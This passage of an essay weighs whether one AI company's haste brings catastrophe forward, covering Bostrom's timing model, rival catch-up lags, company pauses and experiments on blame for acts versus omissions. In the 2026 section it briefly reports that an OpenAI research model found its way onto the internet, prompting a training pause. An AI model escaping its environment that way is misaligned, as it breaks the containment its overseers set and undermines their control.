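or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted for discussion has a table of results, which include these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
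| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the danger is great and research improves safety, but slowly. Waiting is pointless if it makes nothing safer, and a long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly.

Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions to the model. Longer waits generally become better if people care less about the distant future, or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Shorter waits generally become better if life after superintelligence is much more pleasant, or if we give extra weight to the worst off, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. He also suspects that researchers would learn the most about safety once they had the finished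 system to study, so he advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing for some months, or perhaps a few years, before deploying it fully.

Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Delta has a two-month lead. If it followed his advice, it would finish early, keep the method secret and spend the two months on testing, and the public would get the system no sooner than if Delta had never hurried. Delta can't claim his support for hurrying development if it intends to release the system without that pause.

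He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret military projects, or let chips and algorithms improve so much that progress is explosive once the pause ends. Anyone who says that two months of delay would add two months of preparation assumes that none of this happens.

### What the model leaves out

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and considers people's lifespans and well-being but hardly what they want. He thinks most people would find it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. This is a guess about other people's preferences, but Bostrom's model does leave out a good deal that people care about. A grandmother with a bad heart, for example, may prefer to die sooner if hastening AI would endanger her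 grandchildren. Bostrom answers that grandchildren also love their grandmothers, so such concerns may roughly cancel out.

In the comments on the paper, one reader complained that its method implies every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Another objected to judging the matter only by the well-being of people who already exist. Bostrom replied to the second that he would not argue that this stance is correct, but that it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible view, and so is worth examining. In the paper, he states that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He also accepts that a medical breakthrough made without superintelligence, especially one against ageing, could justify a much longer wait, though he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

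Bostrom's model also overstates the number of people who would die during a delay of a few months by more than a factor of three. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives people the right average number of years left to live, but it implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people are at low risk now and at high risk later. When the initial danger is low, the model justifies waiting another month only if this lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. With the real death rate, about 0.06 points are enough. Delta's figure is 0.1, so it should hurry under Bostrom's assumptions but wait if the model uses the actual number of deaths.

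An advocate of speed could still say that we should compare individual complaints instead of adding up deaths. Suppose a man has a cancer that will kill him in May. AI would cure him if it arrived in March, but May would be too late. Delay would mean his death, while haste would lower each healthy person's chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. He therefore seems to have the strongest complaint.

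It can't be right to consider only the strongest single complaint. That rule would let a doctor treat one dying man with an experimental virus that had a 0.2 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth, and we would surely stop the doctor. The idea is still powerful, and doctors and charities act on something like it when they spend more to save a trapped miner than to prevent the next accident.

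### Is delay a form of murder?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, drew a much stronger conclusion from the deaths that AI might prevent. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths that AI could have prevented, had people not stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder".

It is hard to defend calling a company's decision to hold back its own work murder. The cancer kills the patient, and the company fails to save him. If that were murder, it would also be murder to use computers to sell advertising when they could be searching for drugs, or to spend money on a yacht when it could pay for a laboratory. Perhaps we should do far more for the sick than we do, as Kagan thinks, but that view doesn't require calling our failure to do so murder.

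A government that forces a company to stop, by contrast, interferes with somebody else's help. If a man holds a surgeon at gunpoint until the patient dies, it is no excuse that the patient died of the disease. He is like the enemy who pulled away the firefighter's net. Andreessen's charge therefore has some force against compulsory delay.

But it matters why someone stops a rescue. Suppose a policeman blocks Foot's jeep because it would run over a man on the road, and five people drown. He has prevented their rescue, but he has not murdered them, because the rescuers had no right to save them by killing someone else. A government that delays AI because it endangers the public is in much the same position. It may be mistaken about the danger, or far too cautious, and people may then die for no good reason. That would be a terrible mistake, but drug regulators make the same kind of mistake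 whenever they demand another trial of a medicine that turns out to work, and critics usually accuse them of being too slow, not of killing patients.

### The sum for Delta

If we count only people who are already alive, Delta's haste would cause 16 million expected deaths. Waiting two months would fail to prevent at most about 10 million, since about 60 million people die each year. On these figures Delta should wait, but not by a wide margin. The two losses would be equal if each month of lost preparation added about 0.06 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe instead of 0.1.

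The table shows how this break-even point changes depending on what we count. Each row after the first changes only one thing from the first.

| What we assume | Loss if Delta waits | Loss if Delta hurries | Break-even, in percentage points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 10 million deaths | 16 million deaths | 0.063 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 5 million deaths | 16 million deaths | 0.031 |
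| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 1 million deaths | 16 million deaths | 0.006 |
| We count years of life, 15 for each person cured and 40 for each victim | 150 million years | 640 million years | 0.023 |
| We include 100 billion future people | 10 million lives | 216 million lives | 0.005 |
| A death that Delta causes counts ten times | 10 million deaths | The equivalent of 160 million deaths | 0.006 |

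The assumption in the first row, that AI would prevent all deaths, strongly favours haste. Many people die of things that we already know how to prevent without a superintelligence. Some children, for example, die of diarrhoea because they lack clean water and rehydration salts, though the wealth that a superintelligence could bring might help to provide these. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even point falls by half.

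The years that cures would take to reach everyone matter less. If Delta's two months make every trial and every new hospital come that much sooner, about as many people are saved as if the cures reached everyone at once. But trials can't easily be shortened and new hospitals have to wait for nurses, so some of the two months would probably be lost.

AI might also protect people from other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Suppose these have a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and that AI would remove this risk. A two-month delay would then add about 1.3 million expected deaths. That brings the total expected deaths from waiting to a little over 11 million, which is still less than 16 million.

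Counting years of life makes haste look worse if AI only improves medicine. Most people who die are old, and a cure might give them another 15 years, whereas a catastrophe would take 40 years from the average person. But if AI abolished ageing, as Bostrom assumes, the old would have as much to gain as the young. Each person cured would gain about 1,400 years, roughly what each victim of a catastrophe would lose, so the ratio would return to 10 to 16. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for someone who expects AI to abolish ageing than for someone who expects only better cancer drugs.

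Counting future generations makes the largest difference. The table's figure of 100 billion future people is arbitrary, and one could defend a far larger number. Extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a two-month delay would harm them very little. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if we count everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the danger of extinction.

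Some advocates of faster development deny that concern for future generations favours delay so clearly. They argue that AI systems that wiped us out, unlike an asteroid, might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems could be happy, a utilitarian should not care whether the future belongs to them or to us, unless she is prejudiced in favour of her own species. Once we set the distant future aside, we are left with the interests of people alive today, who might do better by hurrying as long as the danger is fairly low.

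This shows that the argument from future generations needs a premise that people often leave out, but not that the premise is false. Nobody knows whether such systems would feel anything, or whether they would fill the universe with anything worth having, and it would be reckless to risk everything on a guess. The argument also doesn't excuse the killing, just as a burglar who murders a family doesn't make up for it by raising five happy children in their house.

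The constraint against doing harm matters most when the danger is smaller than Delta's. If we only count deaths, Delta should hurry whenever a month of lost preparation adds less than 0.06 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a death that Delta causes counts as much as ten that it fails to prevent, Delta should hurry only if the increase is below 0.006 points. Between those two figures, haste would save more people than it killed but would still be wrong, like driving over one man to save five. The figure of ten is invented, and someone who thinks doing harm is only twice as bad as allowing it would put the lower limit at about 0.03.

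This weighting assumes that Delta does the harm. In the copy case, where a rival's system kills people, Foot's account probably implies that Delta merely allowed it. The deaths on both sides would then count equally, and the break-even point would return to 0.06. A company whose haste adds, say, 0.03 percentage points a month could therefore be acting wrongly if it loses control of its own system, but permissibly if it publishes the method and somebody else loses control. This would give people who work with dangerous technology a strange incentive, which is a reason to be careful about treating the copy case as merely allowing harm.

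## How much one developer speeds up the others

The calculations about Delta all use an invented figure of two months. For a real company, we would need to know how much later the same capability would have come if that company had held back. Nobody can observe this directly, because the company did not hold back. But researchers have measured how soon rivals catch up with a leader, and a few companies have withheld a model or paused their work, so we can at least look at what the others did next.

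### How soon rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen more models had topped it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none of them led for 100 days.

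The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini held the top place for 96 days, and its o1 then held it for 98 more, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced the company's o3-pro. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change at the top, even when the difference could be due to chance. Seven weeks therefore probably understates how long a company keeps the lead.

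Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI also measured how far these open models trail the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (about 153.5). The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on tests that are not public and the leading companies don't always release their best work.

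Other comparisons give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed one. The lag also varies from one advance to another. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model trained to reason at length, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

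### Why a short lag proves little

When the nearest rival is seven weeks behind, the leader has brought the capability forward by seven weeks only if the rival would have reached it on the same day without the leader, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another and faces less wind. They can train their models on the output of American ones, reuse methods that others have already tested, and pick up ideas from blog posts and at parties. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. If so, having American companies to follow will get China to today's American level about seven months sooner.

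This is a rough estimate for a whole country. If one American company had never existed, Chinese companies could still have followed the others, so the loss would have been smaller.

A missing company would also leave resources for its rivals. Its engineers would work somewhere else, other firms would buy its chips, and its customers would pay someone for something similar. So the delay we are looking for has three parts:

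delay = the rival's lag + the time the rival saved by following − the time the rival would have gained from the missing company's staff, chips and customers

Suppose a rival reaches a capability seven weeks after the leader. Copying the leader saved it three weeks, but if the leader hadn't existed, the rival could have hired its engineers and bought its chips, which would have saved four. The leader then brought the capability forward by six weeks (7 + 3 − 4). Only the lag is easy to measure, and depending on the other two numbers, the same seven-week lag is compatible with an effect of almost nothing or of several months.

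The formula still leaves out how a leader may change the pace of the whole field, by drawing in money or frightening its rivals, and this effect could matter more. If, for illustration, a race made progress 20 percent faster, a capability that would have taken six years would arrive in five. Measuring how far ahead one company was of another would not reveal that difference, because all the companies would have sped up together.

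### ChatGPT and the race that followed

The best-known candidate for such an effect is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not made it generally available. It announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023, opened it to the public in March, and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February, and its chief executive said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. In China, Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March.

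Spending on AI also rose afterwards. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press reported as $10 billion. Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI, sold $15 billion worth of data-centre products in the year to January 2023 and $47.5 billion the following year.

ChatGPT very likely contributed to at least some of this. Google, in particular, already had the technology and the staff, but its sense of urgency grew that winter. But ChatGPT did not cause everything that came after it. GPT-4, for example, was not a result of the race, because OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and released it seven months later.

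It is harder to tell whether someone else would have started the race soon afterwards. Meta had released a chatbot in August 2022, and in November it withdrew Galactica, a model for writing about science, after three days of complaints. Neither release started a race, which suggests that starting one took an unusually good product. But several companies were clearly close to having such a product.

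How much ChatGPT sped up AI development depends heavily on whether a rival would have started the same race soon afterwards. If the race made progress 20 percent faster and nobody else would have started it, ChatGPT would have brought a capability due in six years forward by one year. If a rival would have started the race six months later, the gain is only 20 percent of six months' progress, which brings the capability forward by about one month. A company can thus be replaceable in starting a race, just as it can be in building a system.

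The effect of published methods is similarly hard to measure. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design on which almost all large language models now depend. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later, and later put Google under pressure with models built on it. This looks like a clear case of one company speeding up another, but we can't say how long OpenAI would otherwise have needed to find a design as good.

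The case of DeepSeek-R1 is less clear. OpenAI showed with o1-preview that training a model to reason at length could make it much better at mathematics and programming, but it did not publish the training method. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Perhaps knowing that it could be done was enough to lead DeepSeek to the right approach. But in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already described the training algorithm it later used for R1, so it may already have been close to building such a model.

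### When a company holds back

Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Holding Claude back did not lead other developers to wait, since OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year after Anthropic trained Claude. According to press reports, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that rivals, including Anthropic, were working on chatbots. If that is right, Anthropic's work on Claude added a little to the haste that Anthropic meant to avoid by not releasing it.

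Still, Anthropic's restraint may have gained some time. If Claude would have affected the public as ChatGPT did, releasing it in the spring would have started the race about six months earlier. Using the made-up figure of 20 percent, holding it back gained about a month. If few people would have noticed Claude, as few noticed Meta's chatbot, Anthropic gave up its chance to be first and gained the world almost no time.

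Something similar happened in 2026 with Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his account is accurate, rivals did not wait for Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro topped Epoch AI's public ranking that spring while Anthropic had a stronger model it had not released. Giving up a lead is a loss to the company, but it does not show that the technology came any later. Anthropic had already built the model, so holding it back mainly delayed public use and deprived rivals of something to copy.

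By August 2026 several AI companies seemed to be slowing down at once. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had made no formal agreement. They soon began overtaking one another again.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model found a way onto the internet, and late that month it withheld an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Other developers carried on in the meantime. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, while GPT-6 Astra shared first place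 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At the end of the month, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took the lead from Opus 5.5 on a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

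OpenAI was not behind for long, if it was behind at all. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, nearly two months after withholding the previous update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That model and Fable 5.2 then topped Epoch AI's index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

These events are only weak evidence that rivals quickly fill any gap a company leaves. The models Google and Anthropic released that autumn had presumably been in preparation for months. If OpenAI's pause made its rivals relax, or made them hurry to exploit it, the effect would show up mainly in models released in 2027. The companies also didn't pause at random. OpenAI stopped because its systems had misbehaved, and a rival with similar systems might have had similar worries.

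The rankings are also too coarse. When Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Fable 5.1 stood at 166. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests and models, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Fable improved. If eight points correspond to four to six months, as in the comparison of open and closed models, then two points correspond to four to six weeks. OpenAI could lose its whole lead during a short pause without the loss being visible in these figures.

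On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from increasing capabilities to security and safety work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which is a different measure from postponing a training run.

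Delaying pretraining should be better evidence about speed than withholding a finished product, since it delays the capability itself. Anthropic also keeps its engineers during a pause, whereas closing the company would free them to join rivals. So the last term in the formula is small for a pause, and a six-week pause might slow the field more than six weeks without the company would, though nobody can know yet. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, and that the products that bring in money still came out on schedule.

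### Discoveries that came twice

The belief that somebody else would soon have made the same advance has some historical support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Charles Darwin wrote out his theory of natural selection in 1844 but did not publish it until 1858, after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him much the same idea. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries made independently by more than one person are the norm in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such discoveries, most of which involved two discoverers.

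We can't work out from a list of discoveries made twice how many would have been made only once. Merton answered that many discoveries that seem to have been made only once are ones that others were about to make when they read about them in print. That is surely true of some, but it is difficult to test. Even when there is a second discoverer, the wait can be long. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists didn't rediscover them until 1900.

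AI development today is much more like the invention of the telephone than Mendel's work on peas. Several rich companies are working on the same problems with similar chips, and their staff move from one to another. This suggests that when one company makes an advance, another would have made it soon after. But Merton also thought that a great scientist makes many discoveries that it would have taken a large number of lesser scientists to duplicate. A company that keeps solving the hardest problems might likewise be replaceable on each of them and still make a large difference overall.

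Other technologies came late, or hardly at all, because people held them back. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely complied until a conference in California set conditions for the work the next year. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no clinic openly did the same in the next few years. Supersonic airliners were a commercial disappointment, partly because the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and none has carried passengers since Concorde retired in 2003.

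These cases show that a technology is not bound to arrive just because people know how to build it. They are weaker evidence of what one company can achieve by stopping. The biologists acted together, He Jiankui broke rules that most of his colleagues accepted, and the airliners lost money, whereas AI companies expect large profits.

In a closer parallel from physics, Leo Szilard asked other physicists in early 1939 not to publish evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in April, and within days German scientists had brought the subject to their government's attention. One refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Yet officials also seem to have taken notice sooner because of the publication, so the Paris group could hardly have said that it had no effect.

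### A range for one company

No one has measured the effect of a single company, but we can put limits on it by filling in the formula. The table keeps a rival's lag at seven weeks, about the median stay at the top, and varies the other two terms.

| What we assume about the rival | Lag | Saved by following | Gained if the leader were absent | The leader's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It found its own way, and would take over most of the leader's staff and chips | 7 weeks | 0 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 week |
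| The two influences cancel out | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| It depends on the leader as much as ChinaTalk thinks China depends on America | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 0 weeks | 14 weeks |

For a company with close rivals, a reasonable range is from about a week to a little over three months. Delta's two months fall inside it. The low end depends on engineers, chips and money moving smoothly to somebody else. In practice, people take time to change jobs, and a new team takes time to work well together. The high end depends on the nearest rival getting half its speed from the leader. Half may be too high for Google or OpenAI, which have large research staffs, but a company that copies a great deal could get more.

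A company that opens a new stage of AI development might speed up the others by much more, perhaps by a year. GPT-4 stayed ahead for nearly that long, and a race that made progress 20 percent faster for five years would also gain a year. The race estimate assumes that nobody else would have started the race in the meantime. There is some case for attributing a year to OpenAI in 2022, but less for companies that joined later, because the money and the rivalry were already there.

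All these figures come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few weeks could grow instead of shrinking, and past lags would be a poor guide to how much one company can speed up later AI development.

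## How people assign blame in experiments and surveys

If one company can bring a dangerous capability forward by weeks or months, the public may one day have to decide whether to blame it. Philosophers mostly consult their own reactions to invented cases, but psychologists and economists have put similar cases to hundreds of other people and have sometimes offered them real money to do something harmful. Their experiments show what people condemn and what they do when acting on their principles means giving up money.

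### The salad dressing

In the first experiment in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania judged John, a club tennis player in a story. Before playing the champion Ivan Lendl in a final, John eats with him at a restaurant. John knows that the house dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Lendl is allergic. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. In both, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

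Of the 57 students, 37 (65 percent) thought that keeping silent was less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one thought the reverse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and as a result the police fine the wrong driver. Here 68 percent judged silence less bad and nobody judged it worse. The students saw the endings side by side and wrote down their reasons, so they hadn't just overlooked the similarity. Most of those who distinguished the tennis endings said that John played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache when he kept quiet.

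To make John's intention unmistakable, the researchers then wrote a new version in which he is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of the 35 people who saw no difference in intention in at least one of the two stories, only 12 still judged the act worse. This suggests that people's assumptions about motives caused part of the original difference, though the new version changed other details too.

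In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. Participants again judged the harmful act more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each ending at random, the one who read about the act would judge more harshly about 62 times in 100. Participants also thought the act more intentional, although the stories gave John the same hope in both endings.

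In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average difference between action and inaction of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. They found some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and Yeung's earlier summary of the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, put the average at 0.80.

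People who judge a harmful act worse than a harmful omission can often explain why. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser asked several hundred visitors to a website to judge pairs of harmful acts and omissions, and then to justify any difference. About four-fifths of those who judged the act worse could point to the difference between acting and not acting. Only about a third could do the same for the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Many people therefore seem to hold the distinction between acts and omissions as a principle, not just a gut reaction.

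### Calling it doing because it is bad

In these experiments, the researchers decided which ending counted as the act. With AI, people disagree about whether a company that hastens a disaster has done harm or allowed it. There is some evidence that how much people blame the company affects which of these they say it did, as well as the other way round.

Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong tested this in 2008 with stories including one about a doctor who disconnects a dying homeless man from a respirator. In one version, the doctor thinks the man deserves to die with dignity. In the other, he thinks the man is a bum who is wasting his time. The doctor makes the same movements in both, but people were more inclined to say that the contemptuous doctor ended the man's life, and less inclined to say that he allowed it to end. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Rodríguez-Arias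 and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about end-of-life decisions in 2020.

This is a problem for anyone who argues that an AI company deserves more blame because it did harm instead of allowing it. If they call the company's conduct "doing" harm because they already disapprove of the company, the label adds nothing to their argument. The same is true of an admirer who says the company merely allowed the harm. The philosophers' definitions are useful here because most of them don't depend on whether we like the agent.

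People also seem to recognise a category between doing and allowing harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland found in 2014 that people describe removing a barrier to harm (enabling it) differently from both, and judge it differently morally. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* asks whether this settles the matter for philosophers, most of whom want to describe common-sense morality but also think that common opinion can be wrong about particular cases. It probably doesn't, but it makes it unlikely that only philosophers would treat enabling as a separate category.

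### Letting somebody else do it

Neeru Paharia and colleagues (2009) studied how people judge a company that profits from a harm through an intermediary. In their scenario, a large drug company makes very little from a cancer drug that it sells at $3 a pill. In one version, it raises the price to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the large company more harshly when it raised the price itself, although patients paid less in that version. People who read both thought that selling the rights was worse.

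In the tennis story, most of the Pennsylvania students still excused silence when they could see both endings, whereas here the advantage of using an intermediary disappeared once people could compare. People here may have overlooked the patients until they saw the two prices side by side. The indirect route also did more harm, so the reversal doesn't prove that they gave indirectness no weight. In the copy case, where a rival uses Delta's published method, the public might blame Delta only lightly if people never ask what would have happened had Delta released the system itself.

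Delegating also makes people less generous. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. When Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let dictators hire an agent to divide the money for them, the strangers ended up with less. Regner (2016) lists this among five studies in which the chance to delegate led to more selfish behaviour.

Another of the five, by Bartling and Fischbacher, measured blame by letting the victims punish. In a group of four, player A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 points each and the other two 1 each. He could also let B decide. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to reduce the other players' earnings. They punished A when he chose the unequal split himself, but punished mainly B when A let B decide and B chose it, although A could have secured the equal split.

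The players who lost in this game knew exactly who had chosen what. After an AI disaster, people would have to work out whether a developer, a company that adapted its system or a customer made the decisive choice. If they behave like these players, they will mostly blame whoever acted last, which gives each party a reason to avoid acting last.

### Twenty francs or an operation

Developers often say that the market leaves them little choice. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to show that markets make people less moral. They offered 124 students in Bonn €10 each if they agreed to have a healthy young mouse gassed, and 46.0 percent took the money. In another group, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of 36 sellers, 72.2 percent were willing to make a deal for €10 or less.

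But the sellers bargained ten times, while the other students decided only once. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. It also replaced the mouse with an operation for a leprosy patient in India.

In their market, two students have three minutes to divide 20 Swiss francs. Each can demand a share, offering the other the rest. A student who makes a new demand must ask for less than before, and either student can accept the other's latest offer at any time. Suppose one asks for 14 francs. Her partner doesn't respond, so she comes down to 11, and he accepts the remaining 9. The experimenters then donate nothing. If either had refused to deal, both would have received nothing extra, and the experimenters would have given 60 francs to a charity, enough for one operation on average.

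Outside the market, one student decided alone whether to accept each possible split between herself and a passive partner. The experimenters then drew one split at random and carried out her decision. The money at stake, the number of people and the harm to the patient were the same as in the market.

The table shows the share of students willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Students who played ten rounds could name a different price each time, so the table classifies them first by their lowest price and then by their median price.

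| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| In the market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

The market had almost no effect, but repetition had a large one. Part of that effect comes from the measure, since a person who decides ten times has ten chances to give in. The median is less affected by this, and it rose too. About 40 percent of those who decided alone for ten rounds named the same price every time, and they were no more selfish than people who decided once. The rest seem to have used a generous choice in one round to excuse a selfish one in another, though Bartling and colleagues don't claim to have proved this.

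The students are unlikely to have thought the choice was innocent. In a separate group of 62, 61 expected most people to call it inappropriate to take 20 francs and lose the donation. AI companies also face their choice repeatedly, each time they train or release a model. A company that has held one model back may feel entitled to hurry the next.

In this kind of market, either trader could save the donation by refusing. Neither could therefore use the excuse that matters most for AI, that somebody else would have made the deal.

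### Eight people and eight mice

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the effect of that excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They compared the 124 students who had decided alone about one mouse with 128 others in groups of eight. Each group member chose privately whether to take €10. If even one did, the group's eight mice all died, and those who had refused the money still received nothing.

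In the groups, 58.6 percent took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of those who decided alone. The difference is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but all the mice died when people decided in groups, while 54 percent survived when people decided alone.

A member who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. Suppose someone would give up €40 to save all eight. If she has a 50 percent chance of being decisive, refusing is worth €20 to her, so she turns down the €10. If the chance is 10 percent, refusing is worth only €4, so she takes the money. Her decision makes the others less likely to be decisive, which weakens their reason to refuse.

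The students' answers fit this pattern, since those who thought they were unlikely to be decisive were much more likely to take the money. Most students still overestimated their influence. About half put the chance that all seven others had refused at more than 10 percent, but it was about 0.2 percent if each of the seven refused as often as the students actually did. Of those who were certain that they could not save the mice, 17.9 percent turned down the money anyway, which is consistent with Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle that we should not take part whatever others do.

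Falk and colleagues estimated from participants' choices and stated beliefs that the death of eight mice was, on average, as bad for a participant as losing about €71. Yet every group let the mice die so that some of its members could get €10 each. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people weigh mice against money, but even a much lower figure would mean that most members would have preferred a rule against taking the money.

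Falk and colleagues also ran a version in which people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. People in groups were again more selfish than people who decided alone, and only those in groups became more selfish when they played a second time. In a version where group members chose one after another, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that somebody had already taken it.

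The students in the mouse experiment learned only at the end that the mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and that the laboratory would have gassed them all if nobody had run the experiment. The students who took the money therefore changed nothing. But they believed otherwise when they chose, so this hardly makes their choices reflect better on them, just as it doesn't help Sassan, the assassin, if he learns about the second gunman only after he has fired.

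In the groups, once somebody had taken the money, a second person taking it made nothing worse, but a second AI company may still shorten the time to prepare or add a dangerous system of its own. Someone who reasons like the students may therefore excuse a company that is making matters worse.

### When anyone can take the trade

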